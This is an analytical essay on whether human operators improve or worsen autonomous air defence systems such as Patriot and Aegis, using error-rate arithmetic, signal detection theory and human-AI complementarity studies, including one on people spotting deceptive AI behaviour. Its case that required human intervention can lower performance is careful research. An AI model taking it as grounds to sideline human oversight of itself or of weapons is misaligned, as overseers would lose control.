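# Human intervention in autonomous weapons under high stress and limited information: when oversight makes results worse

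## How people are placed in the control of automated weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, whether or not a person can stop it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to defend ships, bases and cities against aircraft and missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 militaries have air defence systems. Designers have automated more and more of the work these systems do. With most automated weapons, a person must approve a shot or can stop one, and governments usually present that person as a safeguard. The opposing argument is that a person who is under stress, short of time and missing information can make the outcome worse than the machine alone would.

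Patriot, a truck-mounted missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984, shows where such a person fits into the process. The US Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), an early field manual, describes an engagement step by step. Suppose a battery's radar detects an aircraft heading for an airfield. The computer opens a track, a running record of the aircraft's position, speed, height and identity, and starts scoring it. Friendly signs add points. These include flying through a safe corridor or replying correctly to the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a radio signal and reads the code its transponder returns. Hostile signs, such as jamming or an approach from enemy airspace, subtract points. Every few seconds, the computer uses the total to assign the aircraft an identity. This aircraft has not replied, and the computer classifies it as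 hostile based on its total.

If the aircraft needs 60 seconds to reach the airfield and a missile needs 35 seconds to reach the intercept point, the battery has 25 seconds in which a launch will still protect the airfield. An officer and an enlisted operator watch this time count down on their consoles in the battery's only crewed station. If they earlier selected semi-automatic mode, a missile launches only if one of them orders it. If they selected automatic mode, a missile launches unless one of them prevents it, and it may launch well before the 25 seconds run out.

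### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

Semi-automatic mode requires a person's approval before the weapon fires, an arrangement often called a human in the loop. Automatic mode gives the crew a veto, so the weapon fires unless a person stops it in time. This is often called a human on the loop. An override is any human act that replaces the machine's decision with another, such as a veto or an order to take a shot that the software had not chosen. Patriot operators can give such an order in either mode.

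Approval can come from someone other than the person at the console. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot system, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the US Air Force took over authority for every Patriot shot after two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 and still held it when he wrote.

Work under a veto is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed. Hawley notes that the operator gets information about the process from a computer. The Patriot crew never sees the aircraft, only an identity that the software has computed. If the crew doubts that identity, it must start from much the same radar and IFF data the software used. Bode and Watts describe how supervisory control became the normal job in air defence as machines took on more tasks and operators moved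 from active control to passive supervision.

People can also exercise all their control in advance by setting where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which types of target. Some munitions allow only this kind of control. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, describes two-stage weapons for which a person picks a group of targets. A carrier releases submunitions over the group, and each submunition selects its own target without anyone approving or vetoing the individual hit. American policy also relies on prior limits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and under the text as annotated by CNAS (2023), engagements should stay within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators.

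Experts disagree about how far limits set in advance can replace a person at the console. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) argues that policy should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation and should define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process. Bode and Watts regard the moment of use as decisive. They want operators to understand how the system picks targets, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice, and they want international law to ban weapons that make this impossible. All three conditions are hard to meet in a 25-second engagement. Anyone who accepts that operators often cannot meet them still has to choose between giving up the weapon and moving human control to an earlier stage.

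Patriot combines operator approval or veto with extensive limits set in advance. Commanders give each volume of airspace a status. In a "weapons hold" area, the system engages nothing automatically. In a "weapons tight" area it may engage tracks identified as hostile, and in a "weapons free" area it may also engage unknown ones. Separate point scales for peacetime, heightened alert and war change how readily the computer classifies a track as hostile. The time guaranteed for a veto is also adjustable, from 0 to 30 seconds. The US Army manual describes this "operator override time" as the time a target must stay on the display before an automatic launch.

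### What each mode does if the operator does nothing

Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air defence system, offers similar choices under different names. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems' modes. The "SM" in the name of one Aegis mode stands for Standard Missile, the interceptor the ship fires. The last column follows from the paper's descriptions.

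| System and mode | What the software does | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Identifies and ranks threatening targets | Orders each engagement | No launch |
| Patriot, automatic | Selects targets and fires | Can halt an engagement | Launch |
| Aegis, manual identification | Detects and tracks objects | Judges each track and assigns an identity | The track stays unidentified |
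| Aegis, Auto SM | Identifies threatening targets and alerts the crew | Fires by hand | No launch |
| Aegis, Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet preset parameters | Can halt an engagement | Launch |

The table does not show that both systems have separate settings for identifying a track and for firing at it. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode may therefore approve a shot at a track that only the software has labelled hostile, without checking the label. The US Army manual recommends automatic identification as faster, more reliable and more consistent than identification by hand.

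When the settings are reversed, so that identification is manual and engagement is automatic, the effect of inaction depends on the weapons control status of the area. Every new Patriot track starts as unknown. If the crew never identifies it, the system will not fire at it in a weapons-tight area but can do so in a weapons-free area. The only remaining check comes just before launch, when the system sends the aircraft another IFF query and cancels the shot if it receives a valid coded military reply. The software skips this check if the IFF equipment is out of action.

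The US Army and Navy also use similar modes differently. Kahn and colleagues found that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy assigns several sailors to identify a track on Aegis, a task they can perform by hand even when the ship is in an autonomous mode. They call the Army's practice a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human. However, publicity from NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, describes automation that "minimizes operator dependency" as core to Aegis. Hawley recalls that when Patriot first entered service, the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode. By 1987, the Army's manual listed it as the preferred mode, citing the expected intensity of future wars.

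The name of a weapon's operating mode is weak evidence of whether a person or the weapon decides. Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew will agree to whatever appears on the screen. Studies of "human control" that record only whether a person had a button do not show whether that person made the decision.

### Advice, a single veto and the off switch

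A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions, which a person may accept or refuse. Unlike an autonomous weapon, it only gives advice, and nothing is fired if the operator ignores it. Patriot and Aegis can operate as either. In semi-automatic mode or Auto SM, the software works like a decision-support system for each shot, ranking the targets and telling the crew when to fire. Changing one setting turns the same equipment into an autonomous weapon. Evidence about how people treat computer advice therefore applies directly when an operator must approve each shot. It applies less directly when the operator has a veto, because the shot goes ahead if the operator ignores the screen.

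A Patriot operator can stop one engagement without stopping the system or affecting other tracks. The operator can place a hold on a single target or change its identification, and the software looks for such changes in its last check before launch. According to Hawley, an operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Broader measures have greater drawbacks. A weapons-hold order stops automatic fire throughout an area. Commanders can also put the launchers on standby, as units did in 2003 after the first friendly-fire shootdown. The system then stays in automatic mode and keeps tracking and ranking targets, but it cannot launch missiles. Returning a launcher to ready in effect permits it to fire at whatever the system has already selected. In the most extreme case, an operator switches off the radar's transmissions and loses every track and every missile that the battery has in the air.

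A mistaken shutdown risks missing every attacker rather than the one missed through a mistaken veto, so a good record with one kind of intervention is little evidence of how well people will handle the other. A weapon's design can also push people towards the blunter measures. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot is that its automatic mode is close to all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs.

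### Two kinds of error

Performance here means how often a weapon and its crew make either of two errors, and how much harm those errors do. A wrong engagement is firing at something that should not be fired at, such as an airliner or a friendly aircraft. A missed threat is failing to fire at a real attacker, or firing too late. The US Navy made both errors within about a year. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark*, which did not defend itself in time, and in 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people.

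It is easy to avoid only wrong engagements or only missed threats. A crew that vetoes every shot will never hit an airliner, but it will stop no missiles. Avoiding both errors depends on discrimination, which is how well a person or machine tells real threats from other objects. Discrimination is separate from the decision threshold, which is how much evidence the person or machine requires before firing. Raising the threshold reduces wrong engagements but adds missed threats. Commanders shift this threshold whenever they change Patriot's airspace settings. The US Army manual describes the trade-off openly, recommending weapons hold for maximum protection of friendly aircraft and weapons free for maximum engagement of hostile and unknown ones.

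Missed threats and wrong engagements are hard to compare because they have no common unit. A missed ballistic missile may land in a desert or on a barracks, and a wrong engagement may kill two pilots or an airliner full of passengers. Patriot's software ranks the places it defends from 1 to 8, but the ranks show only order, so an asset of priority 2 does not count as three times as important as one of priority 6. The ranking also assigns no value to an airliner. The commander does that indirectly, by choosing settings. Any claim that a human operator improves or worsens "performance" therefore involves a judgement about how many missed threats one avoided wrong engagement is worth.

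### The argument in premises

The case against requiring a person's intervention in fast engagements can be set out like this:

1. Before the deadline, the operator rarely has relevant information that the machine lacks.
2. Stress lowers the operator's discrimination.
3. Long monitoring leaves the operator unready to act.
4. People weigh machine advice badly, accepting some that is wrong and rejecting some that is right.
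5. Needless interventions have a cost.
6. So required intervention in fast engagements can lower performance.

A single bad veto would prove the conclusion because it uses the word "can," which makes it not very informative on its own. The claim worth testing is that the loss is common enough, in identifiable conditions, to change how armed forces should arrange command.

The argument depends most on the premise that crews do not regularly have decisive information that the software lacks, early enough to use it. Engagement records showing that they do would disprove it. Hawley's outline of the Patriot decision cycle gives people the job of supplying such information. Once the radar has classified an object, they are supposed to "apply outside information and context". This could come from a telephone call from an air traffic centre, but not from a second look at the same radar track, unless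 people read ambiguous tracks better than the software does.

Experiments can test the second premise, that stress makes crews worse at telling attackers from airliners. It would be false if crews under realistic pressure told them apart as well as calm crews did. Showing that stressed crews fire more or less often would not be enough, because they might only be changing how much evidence they require before firing, while still distinguishing the aircraft equally well. The claim about monitoring would be false if people who had watched an uneventful screen for hours took over as quickly and accurately as people who had been working targets by hand.

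Refuting the claim about advice would require evidence that operators defer to the machine where it is reliable and resist it where it is not. Showing that they don't trust it too much would not be enough, because they might trust it too little. Hawley blames over-trust for much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003, but he also warns that operators who supervise too closely during a mass missile attack deny the system the latitude it needs.

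Needless interventions can do harm when a crew cannot reverse a mistaken decision to hold fire in time, or when checking one track takes attention from the others. With a lone aircraft and several minutes to decide, the crew may well avoid both problems. In the airfield example, a crew that holds fire for 30 seconds loses its chance to shoot.

Even if all five premises held, the conclusion could fail in a given setting. An operator who rarely knows better than the machine might still save an airliner once, and that could outweigh many missed drones. The decisive test is to compare how the same weapon handles the same attacks with and without the required person, counting both kinds of error. The result will depend on how good the machine is. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and considers its logic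 too brittle for the crowded and ambiguous airspace where Patriot operates. A mediocre operator could improve the results of a weapon like that more than those of a weapon that rarely errs.

If an overwhelmed operator has only a veto and does nothing, the weapon performs as it would have without the operator, who can make results worse only by intervening. If the weapon needs the operator's approval to fire, doing nothing lets every attacker through.

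## When an intervention helps and when it harms

An operator who overrides a machine corrects some wrong decisions and spoils some right ones. Three numbers determine which effect is larger. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong decisions that the operator overrides, and *f* the share of the right decisions that the operator overrides by mistake. If every decision is either to fire or to hold fire, reversing a wrong one always makes it right. Out of all decisions, the operator then corrects a share *e·d* and spoils a share (1 − *e*)·*f*, so accuracy changes by

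*e·d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

Overriding therefore improves accuracy only if

*d/f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

If 5% of the machine's decisions are wrong, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The operator therefore improves accuracy only if they are more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. An operator who is ten times as likely to override a wrong decision makes the results less accurate, even though their judgement may seem good.

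The required ratio rises as the machine improves, from 4 for a machine that is wrong 20% of the time to 99 for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The possible gain also shrinks, because even an infallible operator can add only one percentage point to the accuracy of a machine that is right 99% of the time. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and a language model could do better together than either did alone. They left one set of factual questions out of the combined tests because the model answered 98.3% of them correctly, which left people little to add.

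### A worked example

Suppose a weapon proposes 1,000 engagements, of which 50 are wrong. All figures in this example are hypothetical. A calm reviewer vetoes 60% of the wrong engagements and 2% of the right ones, which stops 30 wrong engagements and blocks 19 right ones. The ratio *d/f* is 30, and the weapon and reviewer together make 11 fewer errors than the weapon would alone. A stressed reviewer vetoes 40% of the wrong engagements and 5% of the right ones, which stops 20 wrong engagements and blocks an average of 47.5 right ones. The ratio is 8, and the reviewer adds a net average of 27.5 errors.

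Rearranging the condition shows that a reviewer improves the machine's results only when its error rate *e* exceeds *f*/(*d* + *f*). This threshold is about 3% for the calm reviewer and 11% for the stressed one. If a software upgrade cut the weapon's error rate from 5% to 2% and the calm reviewer kept vetoing at the same rates, the reviewer would start to do more harm than good.

The example covers only engagements that the weapon proposes. If the software misses a threat, there is nothing to veto, and only an order to fire can correct the error. The same condition applies to such orders, with *e* as the share of the machine's decisions to hold fire that are wrong. If one in every 1,000 tracks that the software leaves alone is an attacker, operators who fire on their own initiative remove more errors than they add only if they are more than 999 times as likely to fire on a given attacker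 as on a given harmless aircraft.

### What each error costs

Accuracy counts a wrong engagement and a missed threat as equally bad. The stressed reviewer prevents 20 wrong engagements but causes 47.5 missed threats, so if a wrong engagement is *w* times as bad as a missed threat, the veto reduces total harm when *w* is more than 47.5/20, or about 2.4. Someone who considers shooting down an airliner a hundred times worse than letting one drone through should keep this reviewer, even though the reviewer makes the weapon less accurate.

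The figure of 2.4 is based on assuming that every blocked shot at an attacker lets it through. If a second battery or a later shot can still hit the attacker, a mistaken veto does less harm and the break-even point falls. It also falls if reviewers are best at catching the worst mistakes, for example because an airliner on a published route is easier to recognise than a friendly drone.

How often real attackers appear also matters. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a general method for deciding whether a person or an automated system should do a detection task. The analyst estimates the probability of a miss and of a false alarm for each, combines these with the harms and benefits of each outcome and the prior probability that there is something to detect, and picks the option with the better expected value.

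When the method is applied to air defence, the better choice between a person and a machine can depend on the share of tracks that are attackers, even if the person's skill stays the same. In an example with assumed figures, the machine misses 2% of attackers and fires at 1% of other aircraft, while a person doing the job alone misses 10% of attackers and fires at 0.5% of other aircraft. If 10 of 1,000 tracks are attackers, the person misses 0.8 more attackers than the machine on average and makes about 5 fewer wrong engagements. The person is the better choice unless a missed threat is more than six times as bad as a wrong engagement. If 900 of the 1,000 tracks are attackers, the person misses 72 more on average and makes only 0.5 fewer wrong engagements. The machine is then the better choice unless a wrong engagement is at least 144 times as bad as a missed threat.

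### When the operator does not answer in time

So far the reviewer has always answered before the deadline. Suppose the stressed reviewer answers in time in only 90% of cases, and is equally likely to be late whether the proposed engagement is right or wrong. Under a veto, the weapon fires when the reviewer is late, so the reviewer now stops 18 wrong engagements and blocks 42.75 right ones. Both numbers have fallen by a tenth, so the break-even point stays at 2.4.

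When the weapon needs approval to fire, it carries out none of the 100 unanswered proposals, of which 5 are wrong engagements and 95 are right ones. Together with the reviewer's deliberate refusals, this stops 23 wrong engagements and blocks 137.75 right ones. Requiring approval now does less harm than letting the weapon fire alone only if a wrong engagement is at least about 6 times as bad as a missed threat.

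| Reviewer and arrangement (assumed figures) | Wrong engagements stopped, of 50 | Right engagements blocked, of 950 | Reduces harm if a wrong engagement is worse than a missed threat by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, always in time | 30 | 19 | 0.6 |
| Stressed, always in time | 20 | 47.5 | 2.4 |
| Stressed, in time for 90%, veto | 18 | 42.75 | 2.4 |
| Calm, in time for 90%, approval | 32 | 112.1 | 3.5 |
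| Stressed, in time for 90%, approval | 23 | 137.75 | 6.0 |

When a weapon needs human approval to fire, a calm reviewer who misses one deadline in ten does worse than a stressed reviewer who always answers, unless wrong engagements do very great harm. An unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal made without looking at the evidence. Here the weapon proposes 19 right engagements for every wrong one, so missed deadlines stop them in that same ratio. Choosing approval over a veto for these reviewers makes sense only if a wrong engagement is more than 19 times as bad as a missed threat. That view is defensible near a busy civil air route but much harder to defend for a ship under missile attack.

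Lateness probably depends on the situation. Operators are more likely to run out of time when many attackers arrive at once, and in such a raid most of the proposed shots are right. When a weapon needs approval to fire, an operator's failure to respond in time would therefore do more harm than the table shows.

### Discrimination and the decision threshold

The rates *d* and *f* are linked, and signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s to study decisions based on noisy evidence, explains how. The theory assumes that every proposed engagement gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that the machine has made a mistake. Wrong engagements give more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some right engagements look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided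 Decision Making* (2019) expresses in standard deviations. Lowering the decision threshold, so that the reviewer steps in on weaker evidence, raises both *d* and *f*. Raising one without the other requires better discrimination.

On the theory's simplest assumptions, the calm reviewer in the example has a discrimination of 2.3 standard deviations and the stressed reviewer has 1.4, while their thresholds are almost the same. In the example, then, stress makes the reviewer worse at telling right engagements from wrong ones. If stress only made the reviewer readier to veto, discrimination would stay at 2.3, and a reviewer who blocked 5% of the right engagements would stop about 75% of the wrong ones. This reviewer would stop 37 wrong engagements and block 47.5 right ones, a far better ratio than the stressed reviewer's.

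The theory also gives the best threshold for a particular reviewer. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes how this threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome is, and says that someone working with a machine should use a different threshold for each of the machine's two possible answers. After the machine has reported a threat, the person should need less evidence to accept that there is one. With a 5% error rate, and if a wrong engagement is as bad as a missed threat, a reviewer should veto only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong engagement as from a right one. If the stressed reviewer followed that rule exactly, they would stop about 4 wrong engagements and block about 2 right ones, a very small net benefit. If a wrong engagement were 10 times as bad as a missed threat, the required likelihood ratio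 would fall to 1.9, and the same reviewer should veto much more often, stopping about 30 wrong engagements and blocking about 117 right ones.

Training, orders and display design all shift the threshold of evidence at which operators act, even though no operator calculates likelihood ratios at a console. Accuracy scores can hide this shift. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two forms of computer advice can leave people equally accurate while changing how much evidence they demand. A crew that made 40 wrong engagements and missed 10 threats would have the same accuracy as one that made 10 wrong engagements and missed 40 threats.

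Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, extended the theory to an automated alarm checked by a person. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold so that the alarm performs best on its own. Sorkin and Woods calculated that a different threshold is best for the alarm and the person together, and that it depends on the person's workload and way of monitoring. How readily a Patriot battery classifies a track as hostile should therefore depend on whether anyone will have time to check the classification.

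*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that an overseer has to detect errors in the machine's output, whereas most of this work is about detecting an enemy, a fault or a disease. In the paper's account, sensitivity is how well the overseer spots these errors, and response bias is how readily the overseer reports one on given evidence. Both depend on the task, the system and the person. A radar operator may be excellent at telling bombers from airliners and still poor at spotting the software's errors, because the software already classifies the easy aircraft correctly and makes its mistakes on the confusing ones.

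*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists what an overseer needs to succeed. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and skill to act. Intervention must also still be feasible. Failures of information or interpretation worsen *d* and *f*. If intervention is no longer feasible, even a correct judgement changes nothing under a veto, and under approval the shot is blocked.

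### When the person and the machine make the same mistakes

If human and machine errors were independent, a person who judged 90% of aircraft correctly would also be right about 90% of those the machine got wrong. But the same tracks often mislead both. A damaged transponder or a garbled radar return makes a friendly aircraft look hostile to the software, and then to the operator who reads the software's display. This correlation lowers *d* but barely changes the person's overall accuracy. If the calm reviewer caught only 30% of the wrong engagements, the veto would stop 15 of them and block 19 right ones, so the previously useful reviewer would do slightly more harm than good.

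Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 items and 416 people. The tasks included checking facts and spotting unsafe or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Groups of three people, working without help, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse held on 15.5%. Substituting the group's answer for the model's would therefore give a *d* of about 37% and an *f* of about 24%. The ratio of *d* to *f* is 1.5, below the 1.9 needed to break even at this model's error rate, so always preferring the people's answer would make results worse. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right on 78% of items.

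People who had seen three candidate answers from the model before choosing replaced fewer of its right answers (*f* fell to about 16%), but they also corrected fewer of its wrong ones (*d* fell to about 21%). The ratio dropped to 1.3. The team did not establish that seeing these answers caused the change. However, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) provides experimental evidence from a simulated court that incorrect machine support distorts people's judgement of defendants.

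These results also give a reason to keep a person involved. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, against 0.60 between those of two different models, so a human check offered more independent information than a second model did. Using that information is harder, because it requires a rule for choosing whose answer to use in each case. The team tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and answer source, and even with the best rule for each, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources. Xu and colleagues gained 0.4 points in the same way, on items where the model was wrong and people were right only 8.9% of the time. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly reports positively correlated errors between people and language models, and little success in removing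 the correlation by instructing the models differently.

People can also misjudge how certain they should be when their evidence overlaps with the machine's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a machine each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two flags from independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. But if both flags come from reading the same X-ray in the same way, the chance is still 6.5%. People who treat the two flags as independent, a mistake known as correlation neglect, will be far too confident. A Patriot crew could make this mistake when it agrees with a "hostile" label after looking at the same radar and IFF data as the machine.

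Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model of people who make this mistake and asked how results change as the machine improves. When the person and the machine draw on mostly different information, combining them works best until the machine becomes very good, and then the machine does better alone. When their information largely overlaps, combining them is never best, and the best option switches directly from the person alone to the machine alone. The model assumes that people never get better at using the machine. It also assumes that the pool of information stays the same, so it does not cover a new sensor or an operator who gains a separate source.

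### What experiments on human–AI combinations have found

The most comprehensive earlier test is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The paper reports 370 comparisons in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

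The average combines gains and losses that depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Decisions between fixed options, which would include whether to fire or hold fire, showed a loss of 0.27. Tasks such as writing or drawing showed a gain of 0.19 that was not statistically significant.

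One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for two tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. The AI was right 73% of the time at each, so people needed a *d/f* above 2.7 to improve on the AI in either task. People alone scored 55% on the hotel reviews, and the combination scored 69%, worse than the AI alone. People alone scored 81% on the birds, and the combination scored 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

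The finding is limited evidence about weapons. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which resembles approval much more than a veto. Many participants were students or online workers, and the results varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the 2022–23 studies.

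Newer evidence makes it unlikely that the loss was limited to older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which yielded 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers that barely overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, this time by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI alone, or 0.20 short when the team excluded outlying experiments. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the team calls this result exploratory. It suggests that giving a person a separate job may be better than having them recheck every shot.

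Individual experiments indicate how the losses arise. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) let some of their 292 participants adjust recommendations for a prediction task. People were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations. In a lie-detection experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found that people's changes either worsened the machine's performance or made no difference.

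### Unknown error rates in war

This arithmetic needs the weapon's error rate, *e*, and nobody knows what that will be in the next war. Opponents change their tactics, crews may never learn what a destroyed track really was, and peacetime tests include few real attackers. The arithmetic therefore can't show that a specific weapon performs, say, 3% better without its operator.

Choosing an arrangement requires only a judgement about whether *e* is above or below a break-even value, which depends heavily on how bad one error is relative to the other. If wrong engagements and missed threats are equally bad, the stressed reviewer's veto helps only when more than 11% of proposed engagements are wrong. If a wrong engagement is 10 times as bad as a missed threat, the break-even value falls to 1.2%, and if it is 100 times as bad, to about 0.12%. A commander who puts a very high value on avoiding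 wrong engagements can therefore justify the veto with only a vague idea of *e*, but one who gives the two errors similar weight has to find out more about the weapon before deciding.

The operator's rates are easier to measure. In a simulator, the instructors know what every track is, so they can insert wrong machine decisions and count how many the crew catches and how many correct decisions it blocks. The main weakness of these tests is that instructors have to insert far more errors than a good weapon would make to get a usable count, and crews who see errors often will look harder for them.

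Not knowing *e* does not particularly support keeping the person either. Requiring approval for every shot is a bet that the weapon's wrong engagements are frequent or bad enough to outweigh the right shots that the crew will refuse or fail to approve in time. The value of *e* can also jump when the software meets conditions its designers did not foresee, so a reviewer who usually makes results worse may still be worth having in those conditions.

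## How little time and information the operator has

The argument's first premise is that the operator rarely has useful information that the machine lacks. Whether this is true depends on how many seconds the operator gets and where the operator's information comes from.

### A budget of 50 seconds

The time budget is the number of seconds between the first usable detection and the last moment when a decision can still take effect. Suppose a ship's radar picks up a cruise missile 24 km away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres per second. To be useful, an interceptor has to launch by the time the missile is 9 km away. The missile covers the 15 km in between in 50 seconds, so the crew and the software have that long to do everything required before launch. The split of those 50 seconds in this table is hypothetical.

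| Step | What happens | Seconds | Missile's distance at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The radar gets its first usable return | 0 | 24 km |
| Track | Repeated radar looks confirm the object and establish its course | 8 | 21.6 km |
| Identify | The system sends an IFF query and compares speed, height and route | 10 | 18.6 km |
| Report | The track reaches the person with authority to fire | 7 | 16.5 km |
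| Decide | That person approves or refuses | 20 | 10.5 km |
| Launch | The order reaches the launcher and the interceptor leaves | 5 | 9 km |
| Fly out | The interceptor meets the missile | 10 (after the deadline) | 6 km |

The operator has 20 of the 50 seconds to decide. Delays elsewhere tend to reduce that time, because nobody can speed up the radar or the launcher. If the radar needs 10 more seconds to form a track, the operator has 10 seconds left to decide.

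Because of the Earth's curvature, a radar 15 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 4 metres until it is about 24 km away. The 9 km launch distance depends on the interceptor and on how much risk the captain accepts. An interceptor that averages 600 metres per second and leaves when the missile is 9 km away meets it at 6 km. If it misses, the crew has five seconds to notice and launch another, which meets the missile at 3 km. A captain willing to give up that second chance could delay the first launch until the missile was 4.5 km away and would have 65 seconds instead of 50.

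A faster missile reduces the crew's time more than in proportion to its speed. At 600 metres per second, the crew would have to launch when the missile was 12 km away to meet it at the same 6 km, which leaves them 20 seconds. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a student project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, divides air defence into 17 steps and pairs notional threats with American radars. In its hypersonic missile case, an Aegis radar detects the missile at 310 km and the missile arrives 1.5 minutes later, which allows about five seconds per step if the time is divided equally. The project assumes full automation for this case. The only case in which it assumes people make every decision lasts 58.7 minutes and starts when a long-range warning radar detects a drone. These are modelling assumptions, not tests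 of what people can do. A real crew would also have less time than these figures, which run until the weapon arrives and don't subtract the interceptor's flight.

Seeing the missile earlier helps far more than deciding faster. A radar aircraft 5,000 metres above the ship could see the same sea-skimming missile about 300 km away, which would stretch the 50 seconds to 16 minutes if the aircraft's data reached the ship. If nobody detects a weapon, the operator has no time to respond. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026. According to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which describes an Army report obtained by the Associated Press, radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded. Taking the operator out of the firing decision could not have prevented this failure to detect the drone.

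### Ballistic missiles, aircraft and ground targets

Ballistic missiles fly faster than cruise missiles but are usually easier to recognise. Satellites may detect the launch, and few friendly objects climb and fall on such a steep arc. An operator can therefore add little to the software's identification, although Patriot batteries misidentified friendly jets as missiles in 2003.

Crews have more time to respond to aircraft, but must work harder to tell whether they are hostile. If a radar detects a jet at 200 km, flying towards it at 250 metres per second, and the crew must launch before the jet comes within 40 km, they have 640 seconds, or nearly 11 minutes. On radar, an attacking jet may look much like one returning to base. Outside information is most valuable in this situation, and the crew has time to ask for it. More time doesn't guarantee the right decision, however. The *Vincennes*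 crew had minutes to consider Flight 655 and still shot down the airliner.

Planners can spend hours or days reviewing a strike on a building, unless the people or equipment inside are about to leave. The first premise is therefore most plausible for a low-flying missile and least plausible for a planned strike, so policy for one should not be based only on evidence from the other.

### When waiting for more evidence pays

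Longer observation usually reduces mistakes, but each improvement takes more time than the last. In a simple model, every radar look adds independent evidence and discrimination grows with the square root of observation time. If five seconds give a discrimination of 1 standard deviation, 20 seconds give 2 and 45 seconds give 3. An operator whose threshold makes misses and false alarms equally likely would misjudge 31% of tracks after five seconds, 16% after 20 and 7% after 45.

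If a crew faces a single attacker and knows the deadline, it loses nothing by waiting until the last useful moment to launch, and firing earlier means deciding with less evidence. Waiting is a disadvantage when it removes the chance of a second shot or delays work on other tracks. It is also risky when the crew doesn't know exactly when the deadline is, for example because the missile might speed up.

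The ship's choice between firing at 9 km and at 4.5 km illustrates the trade-off between time and evidence. Suppose each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. Firing at 9 km allows two attempts, which together stop 91% of the attackers the crew engages. Waiting 15 seconds longer, until 4.5 km, allows one attempt, which stops 70%. If the wait gives the operator 35 seconds of evidence instead of 20, the share of misjudged tracks falls from 16% to 9%. With both effects counted, waiting lets through about 13 more of every 100 attackers and spares about 7 more of every 100 friendly aircraft.

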